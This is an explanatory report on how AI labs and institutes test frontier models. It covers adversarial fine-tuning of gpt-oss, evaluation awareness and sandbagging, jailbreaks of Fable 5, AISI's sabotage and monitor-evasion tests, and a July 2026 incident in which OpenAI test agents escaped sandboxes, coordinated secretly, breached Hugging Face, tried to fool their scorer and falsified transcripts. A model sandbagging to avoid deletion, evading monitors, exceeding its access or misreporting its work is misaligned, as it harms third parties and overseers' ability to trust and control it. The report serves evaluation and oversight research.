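The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its other abilities. Next they trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web and practised on specialist datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. The hacking version practised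 on 264 competition challenges, with some websites blocked so that it couldn't look up the solutions.

The biology training worked fairly well. Scores rose on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it was more capable. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures. In SecureBio's own tests, the model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, then a leading open-weight model.

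The hacking version barely improved on the professional-level challenges, with a gain within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Web access didn't help much either, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points.

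OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model was below "High", the capability level that requires stronger safeguards under its framework, and it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might get more out of the model by adding back the biology data OpenAI had filtered out. They hadn't retrained the rival open models they compared it with, which made the comparison conservative.

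Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, 17 of which came from METR. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR (2025) notes that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's table shows eight. This may be because METR counted one request as only partly met.

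Some changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on laboratory procedures, wrote a new test that couldn't have leaked into the training data, and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. It also fixed a version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in procedures, that had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI turned down a proposal to apply a stronger scaffold to every test because it expected little gain. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA, explaining in the appendix to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the test was imperfect but removing it would have left a major gap.

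OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so whether a model counted as High might depend largely on that one test. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that its judgment was "holistic." When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. Both o3 and gpt-oss later fell short of experts on the new test as well, which supports OpenAI's conclusion, but outsiders still don't know what score would have changed it.

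METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The exercise is good evidence that a company can attack its own model seriously and improve the attack when outsiders criticise it. It is weaker evidence about the release decision, because the reviewers never saw the threshold the model had to stay below.

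### Insiders and outsiders

A company can test its model in ways that few outsiders can, because it has the weights, the training records and every intermediate version. Even small settings, such as answer length, can differ and change scores. OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests with longer answers than customers could request.

Insiders also have more time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5, at the end of development. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk of sabotage or escape, the best time to act would have passed, because a company's staff use a model, and thieves can steal its weights, before its public release. The developer can run the same tests during training.

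Expertise is more evenly spread than infrastructure. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss method rather than repeat the experiments because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure. That seems right for large-scale retraining. But SecureBio knows more than most AI companies about what stops a novice from growing a virus, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max performed better on METR's tasks with METR's scaffold than with OpenAI's.

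Outside testers' clearest advantage over a company's own testers is motive. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities brings the company extra safeguards, delay and bad publicity. A high score for gpt-oss would have been especially awkward, since OpenAI can't monitor copies that other people have downloaded. An outside tester who finds a hidden danger, by contrast, has done the job well. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies provide free access and tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. Both paid and unpaid assessors still need the company to grant them future access, on terms it largely sets.

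The difference in motive doesn't always decide the outcome. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and accepted the burden of the safeguards. With gpt-oss, it also knew that anyone could download the model and repeat the attack, so a half-hearted effort might have been exposed within months. Outsiders can't run that check on a model whose weights stay private.

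The best tester for finding a high score would probably have an outsider's motive and an insider's access. Government testers sometimes come close to this, but METR did not in 2025.

### Models that recognise the test

All the methods above assume that the model is trying to succeed. If it fails deliberately, the 2% in the earlier calculation becomes zero, and testers will find nothing in a thousand attempts.

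Researchers have mostly studied sandbagging by instructing models to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general-knowledge exam, then told them to aim for a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform on request. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of a UK AISI report by the law firm CMS, the institute found that models could sandbag when prompted, but it had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a case closer to spontaneous sandbagging. A model worked out all the right answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to protect itself.

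A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only during them. IAPS cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% would mean less if the model also often mistook ordinary use for a test. But the fall in disclosure is a problem for anyone relying on the method METR used with GPT-5, because reading the chain of thought can only reveal what the model writes down.

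For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and counted the test transcripts in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An outsider with black-box access couldn't have produced these figures. But cheema also points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or how much to discount its good results.

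Some older evidence suggests that GPT-5 behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test. When Apollo Research tested it for deception, the model showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly, although it often schemed even after considering that it might be in a test. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that the problem will become harder to detect as models get better at concealing their awareness.

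If a model may be holding back on a dangerous task, testers can retrain it by rewarding correct answers, which may bring out the hidden ability. METR expected to need stronger methods of this kind as models approached dangerous levels of capability. A company can use them on any of its models, but an outsider usually can't unless the weights are public. Retraining addresses hidden ability better than hidden intentions, because a model that learns to behave well in tests may have learned only what the testers reward.

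METR faced that difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggested OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR thought a traditional pre-release test could not settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

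## Government tests with and without the developer's cooperation

A government that wants to test an AI model can ask the developer for access or test whatever the public can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's Astra models and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the companies' help. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the developer's help.

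### The Astra models on a hardened network

AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break through. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and weak defences. AISI built a 32-step route through it for the attacker to discover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole route, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

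AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design took likely threats into account and went through a security review, and nobody intentionally planted a way in. A model therefore has to find a route that AISI didn't put there, whereas on The Last Ones AISI knows that a route exists.

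The results appeared on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

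The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate on this network is probably above 78%. Even at 78%, an attacker who could try twice would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If Sol had the same extra access, the error can't have made the network easy, because Sol never got in. But without it, the Astra models might have needed longer or sometimes failed. The absence of defenders seems a more serious limitation, since a real attacker has to avoid being noticed for hours. The NCSC still took the result seriously and responded with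 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion months earlier. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model that rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later. AISI's report came three months after the release.

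A model qualifies as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerned the first. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when a hardened browser opened a web page file, and it gained full control of a hardened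 operating system from an ordinary user account.

AISI's test is relevant to the second way because it covers a whole attack on a defended network, and AISI said the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. This confirms the rating more strongly than repeating OpenAI's tests would have. The result also helps address another worry about voluntary disclosure, that a company might exaggerate. The Critical rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it also served as advertising for the model's capabilities, and AISI's result makes the rating hard to dismiss as marketing.

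If OpenAI had said nothing in September, the public might not have learned how dangerous the model was until December, three months after its release. Even a December disclosure would have depended on OpenAI still giving AISI the models with their safeguards off.

### What Anthropic printed about Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, went to the public. Anthropic let AISI test both at its own discretion and published AISI's conclusions in four separate places in a system card of more than 300 pages.

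AISI and Anthropic largely agreed about Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in six of ten attempts, and AISI judged it similar to Mythos Preview overall. In Anthropic's own tests, it did slightly or modestly better than Mythos Preview. For example, it reproduced 83.8% of the known software flaws in one set, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. No model AISI had tested by then could finish Doing Life, a similar range with basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. Six months later, the Astra models solved Zero Energy.

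Anthropic's and AISI's evidence on Fable 5's safeguards was harder to reconcile. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In a public bug bounty for a similar set of safeguards on another model, about 100,000 attempts had produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task and none that worked on most or all tasks. AISI's testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

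The bounty was harder in some ways, because participants had to complete whole tasks, could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's developer interface, and could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. AISI also warned that the time and effort it spent did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models. Still, another outside partner had reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single questions, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI got past the safeguards by writing a new jailbreak, as a serious attacker presumably would.

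AISI's most worrying result came from testing Mythos 5 as a research assistant on AI safety. The model never sabotaged the research on its own initiative, but when AISI gave it records of work in which the assistant had already begun to do so, it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time. The rate was 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In 69% of the cases where Mythos 5 continued and the earlier record included reasoning, its reasoning did not match its visible output, which AISI counted as covert behaviour.

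Anthropic printed these figures, along with AISI's view that the increase was "noteworthy", but the executive summary does not include them. The list of key findings has only a general statement that the model more readily continues misaligned actions from such records, which Anthropic did not find "fully novel or actively dangerous".

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It called the treatment of safety regressions the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Anthropic had reported the regressions, but without emphasis and beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and thought the problem was common to the leading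 companies.

Simula's criticism of the presentation seems fair, but its summary of the result is also misleading. It says Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, but omits that this happened only when the sabotage was already under way. The sevenfold figure is the ratio of 14% to 2%. Someone who read only Simula's summary would think Mythos 5 often starts sabotaging research. Anthropic's executive summary, read alone, gives no indication that there was a problem.

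Anthropic and AISI openly disagreed about how well people could monitor Mythos 5. AISI gave the model ordinary tasks with a harmful side task to complete in secret, and found it better at avoiding detection than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Against a weak monitor, it completed more than 60% of the side tasks, and the monitor's accuracy score was below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. On two similar tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 worse than Mythos Preview at hiding what it was doing. Anthropic thought the different tasks and monitors probably explained the disagreement.

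AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, while Anthropic rated it as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. One of AISI's own results supports Anthropic's rating. When told to keep certain things out of its reasoning, Mythos 5 did so 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. A model that is worse at controlling its reasoning should be easier to monitor. AISI's tests, at least, did not use the monitors Anthropic relies on in practice, so the question remains open.

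AISI also improved Anthropic's tests. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had used a standard prompt to measure how well models can control their reasoning. AISI pointed out that this could underestimate the ability, and Anthropic switched to a prompt that AISI supplied. At high reasoning effort, the new prompt raised Mythos 5's score more than any other tested model's.

### CAISI and the Chinese models

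CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking because their weights are public. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, summarised the first evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI found that the models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that security weaknesses and censorship might put developers, consumers and US national security at risk. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models. According to Digital Today, CAISI based the estimate on nine benchmarks in five areas and placed V4 Pro close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August.

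The developers had published very little that CAISI could contradict. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests in the documents for DeepSeek's flagship model, and only a hacking score from Z.ai. CAISI later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. Even an imperfect outside test adds a good deal of information when the developer has published no tests for dangerous capabilities.

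Much of CAISI's testing, however, covered things other than dangerous capability, such as cost and adoption. These matter to American companies competing with DeepSeek, but they are not evidence of whether a model can help make a weapon. In a December 2025 evaluation, CAISI (2025) also reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with. The scores are not directly comparable with those in the first DeepSeek evaluation because CAISI had since expanded the set of questions.

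This choice of subjects supports the objection that CAISI, as part of a government competing with China, has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. CAISI has published some results favorable to DeepSeek, including its judgment, reported by Digital Today, that V4 Pro was the best-performing Chinese model. But such an interest could still affect what CAISI looks hardest for.

A government that wants customers to avoid a rival's models has reason to search for their security flaws, and any it finds may well be real. It has less reason to elicit the models' full abilities, because a weak result also helps its case, though a government seeking tighter export controls might prefer the models to look strong. A test score is only a lower bound on ability anyway, so "eight months behind" doesn't guarantee that V4 Pro can do no more than last year's best models.

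AISI provides a partial check on CAISI's estimate. It estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched older closed models, cost much less to run, and had safeguards that were easy to bypass. If CAISI had understated DeepSeek's abilities, we would expect AISI to find a smaller gap. But AISI measured only hacking, so the two estimates could both be right. AISI is also not neutral, because Britain is an American ally and the two institutes have worked together.

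Public weights offer better protection against bias because DeepSeek or anyone else can rerun the tests on the same model. This can expose a false score, but it can't correct a government's choice to measure political answers instead of, for example, help with a biological weapon.

### What cooperation adds and costs

AISI could not have done most of its work on Mythos 5 with an ordinary customer account. It had early versions of the model, the full chain of thought, and private access to the probabilities the model assigned to some of the words it produced. AISI used those probabilities to make its tests look more like real use. In the main sabotage evaluation, Mythos 5 then never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when asked directly to tell real use from an imitation, it was still right 84% of the time.

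A tester with early access may also be working on an unfinished model, under a deadline. AISI tested pre-release versions of Mythos 5 and had to abandon conclusions about how the model behaved on impossible tasks, partly for lack of time.

Working with a company can also limit what the public learns. In its card, Anthropic credits an unnamed "external partner" with the finding that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful questions, so readers can't judge the partner's expertise or ask it for details. Anthropic published AISI's sabotage findings in the card, but decided where to put them and how to summarise them. AISI published the Zero Energy results itself and explained the safeguards and limitations near the beginning.

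The most serious drawback of tests that need the developer's cooperation is that the developer can refuse. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, though it gave access to similar American organisations. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident in AISI's tests, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* does not establish why it withheld this model after allowing AISI to test Mythos 5.

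A foreign government can also obstruct these tests. In June, the United States barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide to comply, according to Simula. The restrictions were temporary, and AISI was still able to test Mythos 5. But because AISI is a British institute that depends on American companies for its most important tests, it may need permission from the US government as well as from the companies.

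### What uninvited testers miss

Testers who can't get the developer's permission can test only open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones. METR lists 15 model evaluations and carried out three of them without the developer's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. Testers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but a closed model's safeguards may hide the ability they are looking for.

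When Fable 5's classifiers detect a hacking request, most interfaces pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic reported no separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because they would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8.

A developer's cooperation can make an enormous difference to a test's result. In a test that asked models to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5, the public model, has the same weights as Mythos 5, but an uninvited tester who ran the same test on it would probably have found a success rate close to Opus 4.8's. That rate would be far below what a trusted partner, someone who stole the weights or someone with a good jailbreak could achieve.

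Astra has similar restrictions. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access for defenders later. It also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so an outsider who spends weeks asking for help with break-ins might well get a more cautious model than other customers do.

A tester can allow for restrictions that the company has described, such as Anthropic's hacking classifiers, but hidden ones are harder to deal with. Simula criticised Anthropic for adding a background safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This was apparently the first version of a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. Within two days of the card's publication, Anthropic changed it so that flagged requests would go to an Opus model instead. Anyone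 who tested Fable 5's ability to do AI research before the change could have recorded a low score without knowing that the safeguard had caused it.

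## The Hugging Face breach as told by its victim, OpenAI and outside investigators

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which is how Hugging Face learned what the model could do. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later published separate accounts that overlap enough to be compared fact by fact.

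OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but let them install software through Artifactory, an internal package store. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

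### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had run "end to end". The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real alerts from noise, had caught the intruder earlier that week. To work out what the intruder had done, staff had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves.

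Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, which were sensible guesses but wrong.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the video of a talk by OpenAI staff, lists the contact under 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the date as 17 July, the day after the notice. The later date is probably right, because OpenAI states it explicitly, while Willison's entry groups the notice and the contact under one date.

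On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Agents were attacking OpenAI's systems by then, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It told OpenAI that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its evidence. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had already recognised the name as OpenAI's.

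Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI went public on 21 July, within about a day of finding out. Its weakness at this stage was in detection, so a stronger commitment to openness would not have produced an earlier admission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

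### Five weeks of partial accounts

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. It did not mention that this alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, or that Hugging Face had helped it make the connection. It did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems.

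AI executives soon publicly asked OpenAI for more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it.

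Hugging Face published its technical account first, on 27 July, with some help from OpenAI. An extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) place more than 40% of them on 11 July. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents could try so many that they still found a way through.

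Hugging Face's account starts on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the break-in to 11 July. The two are compatible because Hugging Face apparently included the agents' preparations on someone else's computer. Hugging Face also wrote that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That fits the 58 hours between the first leak from a Hugging Face server, listed in OpenAI's table of events, and the last action Hugging Face recovered.

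On 28 July, OpenAI added seven points to its statement. It said the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and it named Artifactory as the software with the unknown flaw. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. A day later, it announced that METR and Redwood were investigating.

The most important omission in July was that the agents had worked together. On 5 August, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board (SC Media, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that agents had also compromised Artifactory before the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July.

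*OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (noze, 2026) points out that neither company had mentioned the message board in its July documents. Hugging Face had a good reason, since the board was inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI knew more, because on 20 July, the day before its first statement, its responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They may not yet have understood how much the board mattered, and OpenAI had called its findings preliminary. But by the end of July, OpenAI was giving METR and Redwood copies of the messages, so for at least some days the public didn't know about the board because OpenAI had not yet chosen to report it.

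The talk hurt OpenAI's reputation. Many people who watched the video found the details more unsettling than they had expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*.

The two longest accounts came out together on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages and the outside analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

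### How many agents took part

Hugging Face's technical account described the attacker as a single AI agent. There was more than one, but this was a natural reading of its evidence, since the agents shared tools and launched much of the attack from the same hijacked computer. OpenAI's first statement referred only to "models", and even its technical report doesn't give the number of agents.

The number of agents involved comes from the outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to isolate all of them from one another.

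The investigators also counted the messages, which reports of the Black Hat talk had put in the hundreds of thousands. The copy of the board that OpenAI provided had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After piecing these together, the investigators had a little over 70,000 messages and files. The figure reported from the talk may be higher than this because it included fragments, or messages on earlier boards.

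Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, so it doesn't show that any one of them was an exceptionally strong hacker, as it would have if a single agent had broken in alone. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some took risks with their own exercises to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group had reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing one isolated agent at a time would not reveal what such a group can do, however much effort the testers put in.

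In its summary of 26 August, OpenAI quoted several agents that had refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but it did not estimate how common refusal was. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A search of about 1,300 transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning) found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

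### What the agents were after

OpenAI said in its 21 July statement that the models had gone into Hugging Face's production database to steal solutions to the test.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Many then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have passed at once by submitting the flags they already had.

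The evidence for this motive is good but not precise. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as having expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or transcripts to about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's first explanation therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong.

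OpenAI's documents of 26 August differ in emphasis. The technical report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The shorter summary adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because they were mistaken about the grading. This explanation is much closer to what Wijk and colleagues found.

Keeping the answers out of reach would prevent another attack by an agent that only wanted answers, but an agent trying to deceive its grader would still have a reason to break into other systems.

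OpenAI supplied the best evidence on why the agents went this far. It checked its records and found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues, as outside investigators, suspected that impossible exercises were driving the agents to cheat, but only OpenAI had the results of all its earlier runs.

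### Whether the agents hid what they did

OpenAI reported that agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter the records of their work. It said that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, about 7%, contained actions that agents had successfully falsified. The cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

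These two statements are hard to reconcile. The investigators believed they were reading the real transcripts, the kind OpenAI would have given to a grader if it had used one to check for cheating. OpenAI may have meant other logs or other attempts. It had read drafts of the outside report before the two reports appeared, so it could have explained the difference, but did not.

The two reports agree that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated checks and made little effort to deceive people. The clearest exceptions Wijk and colleagues found were aimed at Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. The agents did not seem to hide their reasoning either. They often wrote openly about wanting to trick the scorer, which gave the investigators much of their evidence about motive.

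### Damage and warnings inside OpenAI

Only OpenAI could report what the agents had done to its own systems, and it did so in stages. On 21 July, it wrote that they had moved through its research environment until they reached a computer with internet access. Its full account, published in August, said that on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tools. They also created network connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products.

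A third model took part on 19 July. It was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI described in August as its next model, but the two models' later training differed. On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, because the third model attacked OpenAI and was not itself due for release. But readers reassured about Astra by that statement would probably have wanted to know that a closely related model had taken part.

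No outsider has published a check of this part of the story. OpenAI says it brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and OpenAI itself describes the results.

OpenAI also revealed, mostly in August, that its staff had seen warnings for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

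On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders found that someone had taken over the system. They rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders overseeing the response had not understood that a message board existed or why it mattered.

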